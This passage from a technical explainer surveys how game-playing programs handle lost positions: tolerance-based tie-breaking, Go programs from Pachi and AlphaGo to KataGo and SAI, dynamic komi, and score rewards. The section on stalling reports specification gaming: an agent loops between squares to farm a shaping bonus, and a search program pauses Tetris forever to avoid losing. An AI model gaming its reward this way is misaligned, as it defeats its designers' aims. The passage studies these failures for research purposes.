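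A designer can instead treat two estimates as equal when they differ by less than some tolerance, but the agent may then again give up some chance of winning. With a tolerance of 0.01, it may lose half a percentage point of winning probability on each move, which could add up to 10 points over 20 moves. In the earlier example, move C was better than the other losing moves by 0.002 when the opponent missed the answer 0.1% of the time. With this tolerance, C would count as tied with B, and a bonus for length would then favour B.

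Comparing moves in pairs can also produce a cycle. Suppose the tolerance is 0.03 and moves X, Y and Z have estimated values of −0.90, −0.92 and −0.94. Z has the largest bonus and X the smallest. Z beats Y and Y beats X on the bonus, but X beats Z on the result. Comparing each move only with the one with the highest estimate avoids the cycle and selects Y. Under this rule, an error of 0.02 in the estimate for X could change which moves qualify.

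Noise is also a problem when the bonus has a very small weight. At e = 0.001, the agent gives up at most 0.05 percentage points of winning probability, but even the full bonus adds only 0.001 to a move's value, and errors in the estimated result can easily be larger than that.

### Stalling

A bonus for lasting longer has another weakness if the agent can postpone the end of the episode. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. A bonus given once for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still change which course of action the agent prefers.

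Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a repeatable bonus that rewarded every move that reduced the agent's straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. By stepping back and forth between two squares, an agent could collect a discounted total of about 2, while the task itself gave at most 1 for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned either task, and nearly all of them ended in loops. Under potential-based shaping, stepping back cancels the reward for stepping forward, apart from a small effect of discounting.

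Murphy's program stalled in a position that it was about to lose. It was a search program rather than a trained agent, and it received no signal for winning or losing. From a short recording of a person playing a Nintendo game, it identified values in the console's memory that tended to rise and combined them into a measure of progress. It then tried possible button presses in a simulated console and chose those that led to the most progress.

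In *Tetris*, where the player must pack falling blocks into complete rows, the program stacked the blocks badly and never completed a row. Murphy suggests that the few points for placing each block looked like progress and gave the program a reason to place blocks quickly rather than well. The program paused the game just before the next block would have ended it, and did not resume. The program's lexicographic orderings ranked values in memory, and none put the result of the game first.

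An agent with a win-only reward could find the same escape. The −1 for losing arrives only when the game ends, so an agent that can pause forever never receives it and gets a return of 0, the same as for a draw. Counting a timeout as a loss removes this advantage. If the designer also uses potential-based shaping, the potential has to be zero when the time limit is reached, or the agent may still gain from letting the time run out.

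Disabling the pause button would be simpler, but Murphy was reluctant to do it. In *Bubble Bobble*, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles, the same program paused for about a thousand frames in a dangerous position while it searched for a good way to continue. It then resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession.

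## Go: programs that fall behind, from Monte Carlo search to AlphaGo

Go programs played badly in lopsided positions years before AlphaGo. They chose moves by counting wins in simulated games, and when nearly every simulation ended in a loss, the counts no longer distinguished good defences from poor ones. AlphaGo's only loss to Lee Sedol, in March 2016, looked like the same problem because the program played several very bad moves after its position worsened. But the evidence from that game points more to errors in evaluating positions than to losing moves all scoring about the same.

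### Choosing a move by win rate

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 × 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. White receives a few extra points, called komi, for moving second. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with handicap stones on the board.

*MCTS with Information Sharing* (Baudiš, 2011) describes Pachi, one of the strongest Go programs of its time. Like its rivals, Pachi used Monte Carlo tree search and finished each simulation with fast, partly random moves until the board was full. A simulation counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, whatever the score. The search favoured moves that had often led to wins, and Pachi then played the move with the most simulations.

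Early Monte Carlo programs averaged the score instead. Developers dropped this because most games of Go are close, and an average score can favour a move with a small chance of a huge gain over one that wins more reliably. DeepMind also designed AlphaGo to put the chance of winning ahead of the margin. One of its developers said the program would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points.

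### Why the counts stop helping

If a move's true win rate is p, the standard error of the rate measured in n simulations is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 1,600 simulations, the standard error of the estimated win rate is 1.25 percentage points at a win rate of 50% and about 0.25 points at 1%. The noise is smaller in a nearly lost position, but the differences in win rate between moves shrink even faster. Suppose one move has 1.22 times the odds of winning of another, and each move receives 1,600 simulations.

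| | Even position | Nearly lost position |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of the weaker move | 50% | 1% |
| Win rate of the better move | 55% | 1.22% |
| Expected wins | 800 and 880 | 16 and about 20 |
| Chance that the weaker move wins at least as many simulations | 0.2% | about 30% |

The search would need about 23 times as many simulations in the nearly lost position to tell the two moves apart equally well. Real searches also divide their simulations among dozens of moves, so most moves receive far fewer than 1,600. Baudiš (2011) attributed the poor choices to this low signal-to-noise ratio.

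In *Analyzing Simulations in Monte Carlo Tree Search for the Game of Go*, Fernando and Müller examined how the win rate depends on the komi, which sets the score needed to win. They varied the komi in positions from real 9 × 9 games and evaluated them with Fuego, another Go program. Near the komi that made a position even, the win rate changed roughly linearly, so each point gained or lost affected it. They expected that far from that komi, the search would quickly settle on a near-certain win for one side, and gaining one or two points would barely change the win rate.

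Running more simulations reduces noise but doesn't correct mistakes that recur across them. Fernando and Müller estimated that Fuego's simulated players lost an average of 4.5 points per move. In one type of position, both simulated players kept missing the same decisive move, and the winner depended largely on how many distracting moves each side had.

Such mistakes can mislead a losing program more than noise does. Suppose an ordinary defensive move wins 1% of simulations, while a crude threat wins 3% because the simulated opponent sometimes fails to answer it. The gap is eight times the standard error of the first estimate, so the program will almost certainly play the threat. A human opponent answers it, and the program gains nothing. Baudiš describes this pattern in handicap games. A strong human who is far behind waits patiently for mistakes, but a Monte Carlo program tends to choose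 the move its simulations misjudge most, which is often trivial to refute.

The search tree should eventually find the right answer to a threat, but the program may then switch to another threat. Baudiš shows a position in which Pachi's simulations usually killed a white group that White could save with one move. Whenever the tree found the saving move after one of Pachi's options, that option lost value, and the search turned to another option after which the simulations again killed the group. This is a form of the horizon effect, in which a program delays a bad outcome until it falls outside the part of the game it searches properly. Baudiš reports that most of Pachi's losses came from errors of this kind.

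### AlphaGo's fourth game

AlphaGo combined tree search with a value network and a second network that suggested moves. It won the first three games of its match against Lee, one of the strongest Go players in history, and played Black in the fourth. David Ormerod and the professional player An Younggil analysed that game for the website Go Game Guru. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported the value network's output around the turning point.

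| Move | What happened |
|---|---|
| 78 | Lee wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre. Gu Li, another top professional, said that he had not foreseen the move. |
| 79 | AlphaGo replied poorly. Its value network gave it about a 70% chance of winning. |
| 82 | Lee followed up with another strong move. |
| 83–85 | AlphaGo's replies were appropriate. |
| 87 | The value network's estimate fell sharply. |
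| 87–101 | AlphaGo played a series of very bad moves. |
| 92 | By this point Lee had taken the lead. |
| 105 | AlphaGo played what An considered the final losing move. |
| 131–141 | AlphaGo played well tactically but could not catch up. |
| 180 | AlphaGo resigned after Lee's move. |

Four of AlphaGo's eight moves from 87 to 101 extended a single row of stones toward the right edge. Move 97 was in the lower-left corner, far from the main fight. Ormerod called the sequence typical of the mistakes Monte Carlo programs make.

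### What went wrong

AlphaGo's play is consistent with two different errors. The value network overrated the position from move 79 until about move 87, and the search then probably chose moves without properly examining their refutations.

Hassabis's account is evidence of the first error. He placed the mistake at move 79, when the network still estimated a 70% chance of winning, and the estimate did not fall until eight moves later. Ormerod suspected that the search also contributed by neglecting an important line that looked unlikely. A tree search cannot examine every continuation, so it can miss an important move that it initially underrates. *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* had already listed capturing races and positions with several accumulating evaluation errors among the situations that gave such programs trouble. But overrating the position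 cannot by itself explain moves 87 to 101, because the network's estimate had fallen by then.

Indifference would explain those moves if AlphaGo had rated every option as almost equally hopeless. However, news coverage reported that AlphaGo resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20%, and the game continued for 93 moves after move 87. If the program checked this threshold every turn, its estimate must have stayed at or above 20% until the end. At that level, 1,600 simulations give a standard error of 1 percentage point, while the improvement in odds from the earlier example would raise the win rate from 20% to 23.4%. AlphaGo ran on more than a thousand processors and could run a much larger search, so noise alone should not have hidden such a difference.

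An's analysis is also hard to reconcile with a true tie. If move 105 was the final losing move, AlphaGo still had a defence during the run of bad moves, and those moves lost it real chances to win. Indifference should have made its play worse as its chances declined, yet it played well again from move 131. In the fifth game, according to Go Game Guru, AlphaGo fell behind after its moves 48 to 58, but it had recovered by move 90 and went on to win. It may not have rated its position as worse in that game, so the comparison is only suggestive.

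Indifference better explains some of the moves AlphaGo made when it was ahead. In the second game, move 167 looked to commentators like a blunder that gave Lee a chance, but AlphaGo won. An suggested that such a slack move might be better understood as a declaration of victory.

The horizon effect fits the timing of moves 87 to 101. They began when the estimate fell and stopped after a few turns, as expected if the search kept finding ways to postpone the loss and then ran out of them. AlphaGo was also exposed to this problem because it evaluated positions partly with fast simulated games, as Pachi did. This evidence is circumstantial. A record of the replies that AlphaGo's search expected from Lee would test the explanation directly, because if the horizon effect was the cause, the search should have overlooked or underestimated the replies that refuted its moves.

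Another possibility is that AlphaGo trained on few lost positions. When a program resigns early in self-play, the value network gets few examples from deep in lost games. People resign too, and DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate about 30 million moves from 160,000 games between strong amateurs. Early resignation can also hide mistaken resignations, since a program that resigns a winnable game records it as a loss. To measure how often this happened with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor, DeepMind disabled resignation in a tenth of its self-play games.

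Missing data from resigned games cannot easily explain the error at move 79, because AlphaGo's estimated 70% chance of winning was far above the level at which it would resign. Missing data might have weakened its play after move 87, but its estimate was still above the match's resignation threshold, which does not suggest that resignation would have kept such positions out of training. Positions that follow a surprising move such as Lee's may instead have been rare in training because neither the human players nor the program often chose such moves.

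### Dynamic komi

Go players had long suggested fixing the fading signal with dynamic komi, which changes the score a program needs to win its simulations. A program that is far behind gives itself imaginary points until it wins about half of the simulations, and one that is far ahead gives imaginary points to its opponent. Many programmers were sceptical because the search would be solving a slightly different game, but a few programs already used versions of the idea when Baudiš tested it in Pachi.

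His simplest version applies only to handicap games. It starts with an adjustment based on the number of handicap stones and reduces it steadily to zero:

adjustment = 7 × (number of handicap stones) × (1 − move number/200).

With six handicap stones, the adjustment is 42 points at the start, 21 at move 100 and zero from move 200. If Pachi plays Black, a simulation counts as a win only if Pachi wins by more than the adjustment. If it plays White, the adjustment is added to its score. A handicap stone is worth about 14 points, so the formula cancels only part of the handicap. Baudiš found that the precise value per stone made little difference.

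The more general version responds to the search results. Baudiš divided the thinking time for each move into slices and adjusted the komi after each slice:

- If Pachi won fewer than 45% of the simulations, the komi moved one point in its favour.
- If Pachi won more than 50%, the komi moved one point against it.
- If an extra burden on Pachi had pushed its win rate below 45%, the program did not impose a burden that large again in that game.

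For the first 20 moves, Pachi used the simpler formula because the estimates were still unstable. It never gave itself more than 30 imaginary points, and it gave itself none once the game was about 95% complete, so that it could detect a lost game and resign. All the slices shared one search tree, so the tree mixed results from different komi, but Baudiš did not find this very harmful.

Suppose Pachi is 12 points behind and wins 1% of its simulations. After about 12 adjustments to the komi, it wins nearly half of them, and a move that saves two points now visibly changes the win rate. Pachi can then defend the score and wait for its opponent to make mistakes, as a patient human would. The adjusted komi also gives observers a rough estimate of the score, which the win rate alone does not.

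Like other tie-breakers, the method can make the program give up a chance of winning in exchange for a smaller loss. Suppose one move leads to a certain loss by 5 points, while another wins 10% of the time and otherwise loses by 40. If Pachi has given itself 10 imaginary points, the certain loss counts as a win in every simulation, so the program will choose it over the only move that could win the real game.

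### Results in handicap and even games

Handicap games test a program both when it is ahead and when it is behind, because Black starts with a large advantage. Baudiš matched Pachi against GNU Go, an older program that did not choose moves by win rate, with between one and six handicap stones. Dynamic komi clearly improved Pachi's results as Black, and even the simple formula brought a large gain. As White, Pachi did not benefit from the formula, but it did benefit from the version that responded to the search results.

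The evidence for losing positions therefore comes mainly from the games Pachi played as White. Its opponent in those games was GNU Go at its weakest practical setting, which was likely to make the mistakes that a patient defence depends on. Baudiš did not test whether the same defence would work against a strong player.

Even games showed smaller gains. The figures below are for the version that responds to the win rate.

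| Opponent | Time per game | Pachi's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GNU Go, with Pachi not using dynamic komi | 3.6 minutes | 27.3% ± 3.2 |
| GNU Go | 3.6 minutes | 29.0% ± 2.6 |
| Pachi without dynamic komi | 3.6 minutes | 54.2% ± 3.4 |
| Pachi without dynamic komi | 10 minutes | 55.6% ± 2.2 |
| Pachi without dynamic komi | 20 minutes | 59.4% ± 3.2 |
| Pachi without dynamic komi | 30 minutes | 58.3% ± 3.4 |

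The gain against GNU Go was too small to be statistically significant. The gains against Pachi itself were clearer, but games between two versions of one program often exaggerate an improvement. For example, Baudiš and Gailly (2012) report in *PACHI* that adding a second processor core gained 380 points on the Elo scale of playing strength when Pachi played itself, but only 150 when it played Fuego.

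Another version, which adjusted the komi by the average score of the simulations, won 46% of its games against unmodified Pachi. Whether shifting the komi helps therefore depends on the rule for shifting it.

By November 2011, the developers had replaced the version that responded to the win rate. Baudiš and Gailly (2011), in the conference presentation *Pachi*, called that version promising but reported "scaling problems". The new method used the handicap formula early in the game and afterwards raised the target only when Pachi was winning more than about 85% of its simulations. This stopped Pachi from playing silly-looking moves on the way to half-point wins. As Baudiš and Gailly describe it, however, the method did nothing more to help Pachi when it was losing once the handicap formula no longer applied.

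Dynamic komi suited simulations better than a value network like AlphaGo's. A program can score a finished simulation with any komi, but a network trained on games with one komi estimates the chance of winning only under that komi. Researchers later trained networks to estimate win rates for many values of komi at once, and other programs were also trained to predict the score.

### Grading each simulation

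Instead of moving the line between winning and losing, a program can keep that line and record how convincing each result was. Pepels and colleagues tested this idea alongside their bonus for game length. At the end of each simulation, their program measures the quality q of the winner's final position, for example by the winner's lead in pieces. It then compares q with the average for earlier simulations won by the same player:

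λ = (q − average q)/(standard deviation of q).

An S-shaped function converts λ into a number b between −1 and 1:

b = −1 + 2/(1 + e^(−kλ)),

where k sets how steeply the function rises. A win counts as 1 + ab and a loss as −(1 + ab), where a sets the size of the bonus. With k = 2 and a = 0.25, a defeat that is one standard deviation more convincing than average counts as −1.19, and one that is equally far below average counts as −0.81.

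These grades let the search compare moves even when it loses every simulation. The bonus varies by at most 0.25 in either direction, so its standard error over 1,600 lost simulations is no more than about 0.006. A move that consistently makes defeats narrower would therefore stand out.

In each test, Pepels and colleagues ran 5,000 games between the program with a bonus and the same program without one, at one second per move. In the results below, the program set the size of the bonus from its own simulations, and a 50% win rate would mean no improvement.

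| Game | Measure of quality | Win rate with quality bonus | Win rate with quality and length bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | Winner's lead in pieces | 74.8% | 77.9% |
| Cannon | Winner's lead in pieces | 65.9% | 72.5% |
| Chinese Checkers | How few of the loser's pieces had reached their goal | 65.7% | 69.9% |
| Amazons | Moves still available to the winner | 64.5% | 65.9% |
| Checkers | Winner's remaining pieces | 53.8% | 53.6% |
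| Pentalath | How short the loser's longest useful row was | 46.6% | 50.7% |

The quality bonus reduced the win rate in Pentalath, where the quality measure took relatively long to calculate. With five seconds per move, the win rate with the bonus fell from 65.9% to 54.7% in Cannon but rose slightly, to 76.3%, in Breakthrough. A quality measure can help both strong and weak searches, but the gain depends on the game.

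These tests all used full games, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from better defence in lost positions. The bonus also affects close positions, where piece counts may help the search choose sound moves long before either side is losing. Pepels and colleagues did not test Go, although they cite earlier work in which score bonuses improved Go programs. For a time, Pachi also mixed a small share of the score into its simulation results, but Baudiš found that this made little difference.

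## Go: rewarding the score as well as the win

A reward equal to the final margin would distinguish a loss by two points from a loss by fifty, without the imaginary points of dynamic komi. Go programmers commonly said that training on the score did not work. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) found no published evidence for this claim, so they tested it. Their program learned to play sensible Go but was much weaker than a similar program trained on wins. The more successful programs KataGo and SAI kept winning as the main aim and used the score in other ways.

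### Training on the score alone

Leela Zero Score is a modified version of Leela Zero, an open-source program that closely follows AlphaGo Zero. The modified program's network predicts the final point difference instead of who will win, and its search favours moves with a high expected score. Pasqualini and colleagues trained it on a 9 × 9 board to save computing time. The program never resigned, because a player who maximizes score should keep playing as long as there are points to gain.

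After each batch of 2,000 self-play games, a newly trained network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games between them. The score therefore affected how networks were trained, but wins determined which ones were kept. Training stopped after 1.4 million self-play games, when 40 batches in a row had produced no better network.

Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, then played 15 games against the best network and won 14. The program's only win came in one of the five games in which it ran 20,000 simulations per move instead of 400. It had a clear advantage in several of the games it lost. In balanced positions, it often played for a larger margin when a narrow win was available, and lost as a result. It also seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better result elsewhere, and it failed to predict such sacrifices by its opponent.

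Maximizing the average score can produce this overreaching. Suppose one move wins by 1 point for certain, while another wins by 20 points 40% of the time and loses by 8 points otherwise. The second move gains 3.2 points on average, so a program that maximizes the average score chooses it and loses 60% of its games. If the program also overrates its attacks, as Metta's games suggest, it will make such choices more often.

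Pasqualini and colleagues next matched the best network against four versions of SAI, a program trained on wins. Leela Zero Score won 98.5% of its games against a version rated about 2,000 Elo, 92.5% against one rated 2,500, 48% against one rated 3,000 and 15.5% against one rated 3,500. After a similar number of self-play games in its own training, SAI was rated about 1,500 points higher than Leela Zero Score. Under the Elo formula, a program rated that far below its opponent would win fewer than one game in 5,000.

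Because Go involves no chance and any win has a better score than any loss, maximizing the score conflicts with winning only when the program's estimates are uncertain. Pasqualini and colleagues mention that the program may also have been weaker because a single point can change the winner, which might make training on scores unstable. A single training run cannot show how much of the gap came from the different aim and how much from a target that was harder to learn. The published results also don't separate out the program's play when it was behind, when a score reward should help most.

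The result does not hold in every game. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compared the two rewards in Carcassonne, a tile-laying game that players win on points. One tree-search program received +1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss, and the other received the difference in scores. With 400 simulations per move, the score-based program won 48 of 50 games when it moved second and 45 of 50 when it moved first. Neither program trained a network, and with so few simulations, the score may have given the search more information than a win or loss.

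### Why a losing program should gamble

A losing Go program has the same reason to take risks as a losing soccer team that attacks in the last minutes. In a later version of the Leela Zero Score study, Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues concluded that an agent playing for the win prefers moves that make the final score more variable when it is losing.

Suppose a player must choose between a safe move and a wild one. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the points each move gains over the rest of the game. The winning chances are calculated from a normal distribution of gains.

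| | Average gain | Standard deviation | Chance of winning from 3 points behind | Chance of winning from 3 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe move | 1 | 1 | 2.3% | 99.997% |
| Wild move | −2 | 6 | 20% | 57% |

From 3 points behind, the player needs to gain more than 3. A gain of 3 is two standard deviations above the safe move's average, but only five-sixths of one above the wild move's. The wild move therefore wins almost nine times as often, even though it scores 3 points less on average. A player maximizing score would always choose the safe move because of that difference in averages. From 3 points ahead, choosing the wild move would lose more than two-fifths of the games the player would otherwise win. The wild move becomes the better choice when the player is more than 1.6 points behind. At exactly 1.6 behind, both moves win about 27% of the time.

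Go has no dice, so the spread of scores here reflects what the players cannot calculate. A complicated fight has a definite result under perfect play, but neither side knows it, and either may make a mistake. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, notes that strong players of many strategy games look for complications when losing and for simple moves when winning.

The two moves in the table are far from tied at 3 points behind, so wild play from behind is not evidence of indifference. In a real game, an observer could test for a tie by playing out both moves many times against the same opponent. If the wild move did not win more often, either the moves were tied or choosing the wild one was an error.

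As the deficit grows, the wild move remains better than the safe one in theory, but its advantage becomes too small for a search of ordinary size to detect. At 15 points behind, the wild move still wins 0.23% of the time, or about 4 of 1,600 simulations. At 30 points behind, it wins about once in 20 million games, and the safe move effectively never wins.

Wu, who posts as lightvector, described a similar choice in the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*. A program can play a predictable endgame and lose by about 4 points, or start a complicated fight that it occasionally wins. If it chooses the fight, it might lose by 20 points on average, even though 4 extra points would have made the game even.

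This matters to anyone who uses the score to judge mistakes. If the game had been even until the player lost 4 points through an endgame error, the average score would fall from 0 to −20, making the error look five times as large as it was. Wu proposed training the network to estimate how many points would make the game fair, which would reduce the efficiency of self-play by several percent. lightvector explained that Wu kept the old average for choosing moves because he worried that replacing it would make combining the two aims mathematically inconsistent.

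### KataGo's bounded score term

KataGo is Wu's open-source Go program. It learns by self-play as AlphaZero does, but its search adds a limited reward for the score. If x is the final score difference, Wu defines the total reward as

sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b).

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board and c sets the weight of the score. Wu used c = 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main training run and 0.4 for the remaining 17 days. The arctangent rises steeply near x₀ and flattens out on both sides, so the score term stays between −c and c. With c = 0.4, the score term varies by at most 0.8, while the first term differs by 2 between a win and a loss. A certain win is therefore always worth more than a certain loss.

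At the start of each search, the program sets x₀ to the score that its network expects from the current position. Without this step, the score term would weaken in the positions where a losing player needs it. Suppose KataGo is choosing between certain losses of 40 and 42 points on a 19 × 19 board. If x₀ stayed at 0, the smaller loss would be worth only about 0.005 more. With x₀ at −41, it is worth about 0.027 more, because the curve is steepest near x₀.

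Near x₀, each extra point is worth about two-thirds of a percentage point of winning probability. KataGo can therefore give up some chance of winning for more points, as can any program with a lasting score bonus. How often this changes its choice of move depends on how many points a failed gamble loses.

In the earlier example, where the program is 3 points behind, the wild move raises the winning probability from 2.3% to 20%, which adds 0.36 to the reward. With x₀ at −3, the move's lower and more variable score subtracts only about 0.04, so KataGo still plays it.

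The comparison changes when a failed gamble loses by many points. In the earlier dynamic komi example, the choice is between a certain loss by 5 points and a move that wins 10% of the time but otherwise loses by 40. If the winning line wins by 1 point and x₀ is −5, the certain loss is worth −1 and the gamble about −1.04, so the search chooses the certain loss. It switches to the gamble once the chance of winning exceeds about 11.6%. A program given 10 imaginary points under dynamic komi would never switch.

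The shape of the curve also limits overreaching, a limit that Leela Zero Score lacked. A gain of 20 points is worth less than 20 times a gain of one point, so the search has little incentive to pursue unlikely but very large gains.

None of Wu's comparison runs removed only the reward for score, so he did not measure its effect on playing strength. He also trained a version of KataGo that did not predict the final score or the eventual owner of each point on the board. Those predictions give the network more detailed feedback about why it won or lost. After about two days of training, the version without them was 190 Elo points weaker than the full program, which had reached the same strength as that version with only about three-fifths as much training. Jane Street's *Accelerating Self Play Learning in Go*, a blog post from the trading firm where Wu worked, credits score maximization with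 faster learning and reasonable play in handicap games.

### Handicap games and lost positions in training

KataGo also learns from lost positions that other programs seldom train on. AlphaGo Zero usually resigned hopeless self-play games, but KataGo plays every game to the end. Once the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns, KataGo searches less to finish faster and records fewer positions for training. It keeps all of them at an estimate of 5%, about half at 2.5% and a tenth near zero. Wu notes that these positions are still useful for training because good moves lead to better scores than bad ones even after the winner is decided.

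The training games also start from unequal conditions. In 5% of them, Black gets up to three extra moves at the start, depending on board size. KataGo usually adjusts the komi to compensate White, but in a tenth of these handicap games it leaves White at a disadvantage. It also varies the komi between games, usually by about a point but occasionally by 10 or more. Wu introduced this variety mainly to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games, and expected it to have little effect on strength.

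A reward for score does not fully prepare White for a handicap game. White starts far behind but is usually the stronger player, and can expect Black to make more mistakes. A network trained on games between equals underestimates White's chances. KataGo's developers added a setting, playoutDoublingAdvantage, to correct this. It makes the network evaluate a position as if one side searched more than the other, and each additional unit doubles the assumed advantage.

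In the forum thread *KataGo new run*, Wu suggested using the setting's "aggressive mode" to review games played as White with a handicap. For Black, he expected the same assumption to favour solid moves that avoid unnecessary fights, even if they give up a little of the lead. He was cautious because he had only recently written the code and had not played much with it. By default, KataGo assumes equal sides in an even game.

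The setting changes the assumed opponent but not the reward. It corresponds to raising ε in the earlier example with three losing moves, which makes move C, the trap, clearly better than the other two. The score term can't do this, because it values points whether or not the opponent is likely to make a mistake. The two fixes can conflict, because a trap that fails may lose points.

### SAI's win-rate curves

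SAI uses the score to change how its search compares moves, while its training still depends only on wins and losses. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) introduced the method, and *SAI* extended it to 9 × 9 Go. For each position, the network estimates the chance of winning if the player received x bonus points:

ρ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(d + x))).

Here d is the expected final score difference under the current komi, and β measures how certain that estimate is. With −d bonus points, the player would have an even chance of winning. A large β makes the curve steep, so a point or two decides the game when it is nearly even.

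Results under one komi would not be enough to learn the whole curve, so the developers let self-play games branch. From a randomly chosen position, the program starts a second game with the komi changed to give both sides roughly equal chances. A position lost in the original game can then supply useful results. An older network had estimated 41 separate win rates, for score handicaps from −20 to 20, but Morandin, Amato and colleagues considered that approach unreliable because it used a single game to train all 41.

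During play, two settings between 0 and 1, λ and μ, shift the search to a more informative part of the curve. SAI finds the number of bonus points that would move its estimated winning chance a fraction λ of the way to 50%. It does the same for μ, which cannot exceed λ, and averages the curve between the two bonuses. When both settings are 0, SAI plays only for the win. When both are 1, it treats every position as even and tries to gain as many points as possible.

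The next table shows the effect on a player who is 10 points behind with β = 0.5. One move keeps the deficit at 10, and a better one reduces it to 8.

| Setting | Value with a 10-point deficit | Value with an 8-point deficit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = μ = 0 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 points |
| λ = 0.5, μ = 0 | 7.3% | 16.2% | 8.9 points |
| λ = μ = 0.5 | 25.3% | 48.0% | 22.6 points |
| λ = μ = 1 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |

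Only the first row contains estimates of the real winning chance. The others deliberately overstate it so that the two-point improvement stands out from estimation errors. Dynamic komi has the same purpose, but SAI gets the adjusted values from a curve it has already learned, without running simulations under a different komi.

### Results with SAI

*SAI* tested three strong networks against equally strong and weaker networks, usually with 1,000 simulations per move and 400 games for each combination. The weakest opponent's level was between strong amateur and professional. The figures below are the strong networks' average win rates.

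| Setting | Black against itself | White against itself | Black against the weakest network | White against the weakest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = μ = 0 | 30.0% | 69.2% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| λ = 0.5, μ = 0 | 22.5% | 61.8% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 11.5% | 57.3% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| λ = 1, μ = 0.5 | 0.5% | 50.8% | 70.2% | 85.2% |
| λ = μ = 1 | 0.5% | 43.8% | 60.2% | 80.8% |

Against the weakest network, the program playing White with λ = 1 and μ = 0 won by an average of 16.6 points instead of 7.5, while its win rate fell by less than a percentage point. Against an equal opponent, the same setting cut Black's win rate by more than half.

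Most of Black's losses came from using the setting when behind. SAI's networks estimate the fair komi for 9 × 9 Go at 7 points, so Black starts slightly behind under the usual 7.5. In another test, the program applied λ = 1 and μ = 0.5 only when it estimated its winning chance at more than 50%. Playing Black against itself, it then won 26.8% of games, compared with 0.8% when the setting was always on. White benefited less from the restriction. With the threshold at 70%, it won only 60% of its games, compared with 69.2% without the setting.

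For example, a program that is 3 points behind but treats the game as even chooses the move more likely to gain points. The safe move gains points 84% of the time and the wild move 37%, so the program chooses the safe move. It then wins 2.3% of its games, instead of the 20% it would win with the wild move.

Playing for points helped in one very bad position against the weakest network. The strong networks played White, Black started with two stones on the board, and the komi was 6.5. With λ = 0, two of the three strong networks won less than 5% of their games. With λ = 0.5, those two won 12.0% and 22.5%. The third, which had already done better with λ = 0, showed no noticeable change, and raising λ to 1 did not help any of them further. In three less extreme handicap settings, λ = 0.5 had inconsistent effects.

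These are among the few direct measurements of how well a score-based fix works in nearly lost games. They support patience only when the deficit is large and the opponent is likely to make mistakes. *SAI* suggests a program that plays for points until an opponent's error makes the game winnable again, then plays for the win, but it does not test one.

Much of SAI's handicap strength did not depend on changing λ. When the strong networks gave the weakest one extra points but still played only for the win, their win rate fell from 97% with no extra points to 64.4% with 6 and 16.4% with 8. *SAI* tentatively attributes this strength to the network's choice of moves, which the network learned partly from the branched games. If that is right, the variety of training positions contributed at least as much as the way the program used the score.

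### The case for leaving the reward win-only

AlphaZero used the same win, draw or loss reward for Go, chess and shogi. Chess and shogi have no final margin comparable to the score in Go, so a score term would have made the method less general. The reward also matches the usual aim of a competitive game.

SAI's developers made the same choice when they wanted to beat people. With λ = μ = 0, the program won all three of its games against the professional Hayashi Kozo. It used the same setting against Oh Chimin, an amateur of professional strength, while the organisers increased its handicap after each win. It won the first three games, lost as White with a 6-point penalty, and then won as Black with the same penalty. In that last game, SAI estimated its chance of winning at 33.8% before a mistake by Oh raised the estimate to 64.7%. A program playing only for the win can therefore hold a bad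 position long enough for a strong opponent to make a mistake, at least when its training has covered such positions.

*SAI* acknowledges that this choice led to a number of slack moves in the games against both players. To measure such moves, the developers had the win-only program Leela Zero and one of SAI's strong networks each play White against the weakest network. Leela Zero won all 200 of its games, while SAI, with λ = 1 and μ = 0, won 194. Two strong amateurs then reviewed 20 wins by each program without knowing which was which. They put the average winning margin at 6.3 points for Leela Zero and 16.0 for SAI, and found no suboptimal moves in 11 of Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's. Leela Zero's six extra wins matter more in a tournament, but SAI's moves are better examples for a student replaying the games.

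A score reward makes most sense when the user wants something besides wins, such as analysis, teaching or handicap play. Wu gives analysis and handicap games as the reasons for adding the score term to KataGo. The evidence from SAI favours playing for the win in even games against equally strong opponents, especially from behind. KataGo's score term is much smaller, so it should reduce winning chances less than SAI's stronger settings do, but the exact effect is unknown without a direct comparison.

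### KataGo's current networks

According to KataGo's project description, the program takes account of the score, which enables strong handicap play from far behind and reduces slack endgames when it is winning. Wu was more measured in his forum comments in *KataGo new run*, where he called the program "partly but not completely score maximizing" and said it might still prefer safe or aggressive moves depending on whether it was ahead or behind.

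KataGo's *Extra Networks* page warns that Lionffen b24c64, a small network released by an outside contributor in September 2025, "might be fragile and play poor moves when behind". The network seems to have been optimized for matches against superhuman opponents, and the site says it may be unsuitable for reviewing games. The warning comes without test results and does not apply to the official networks.

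The suspected cause is plausible, because superhuman opponents rarely give up a winning position and so provide little practice in exploiting mistakes. KataGo's search can still reward a better score when it runs such a network, but it relies on the network to suggest defensive moves and estimate where they lead. If those estimates are poor in lost positions, the score term will favor the wrong moves.

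## Chess: lost endgames and games at piece odds

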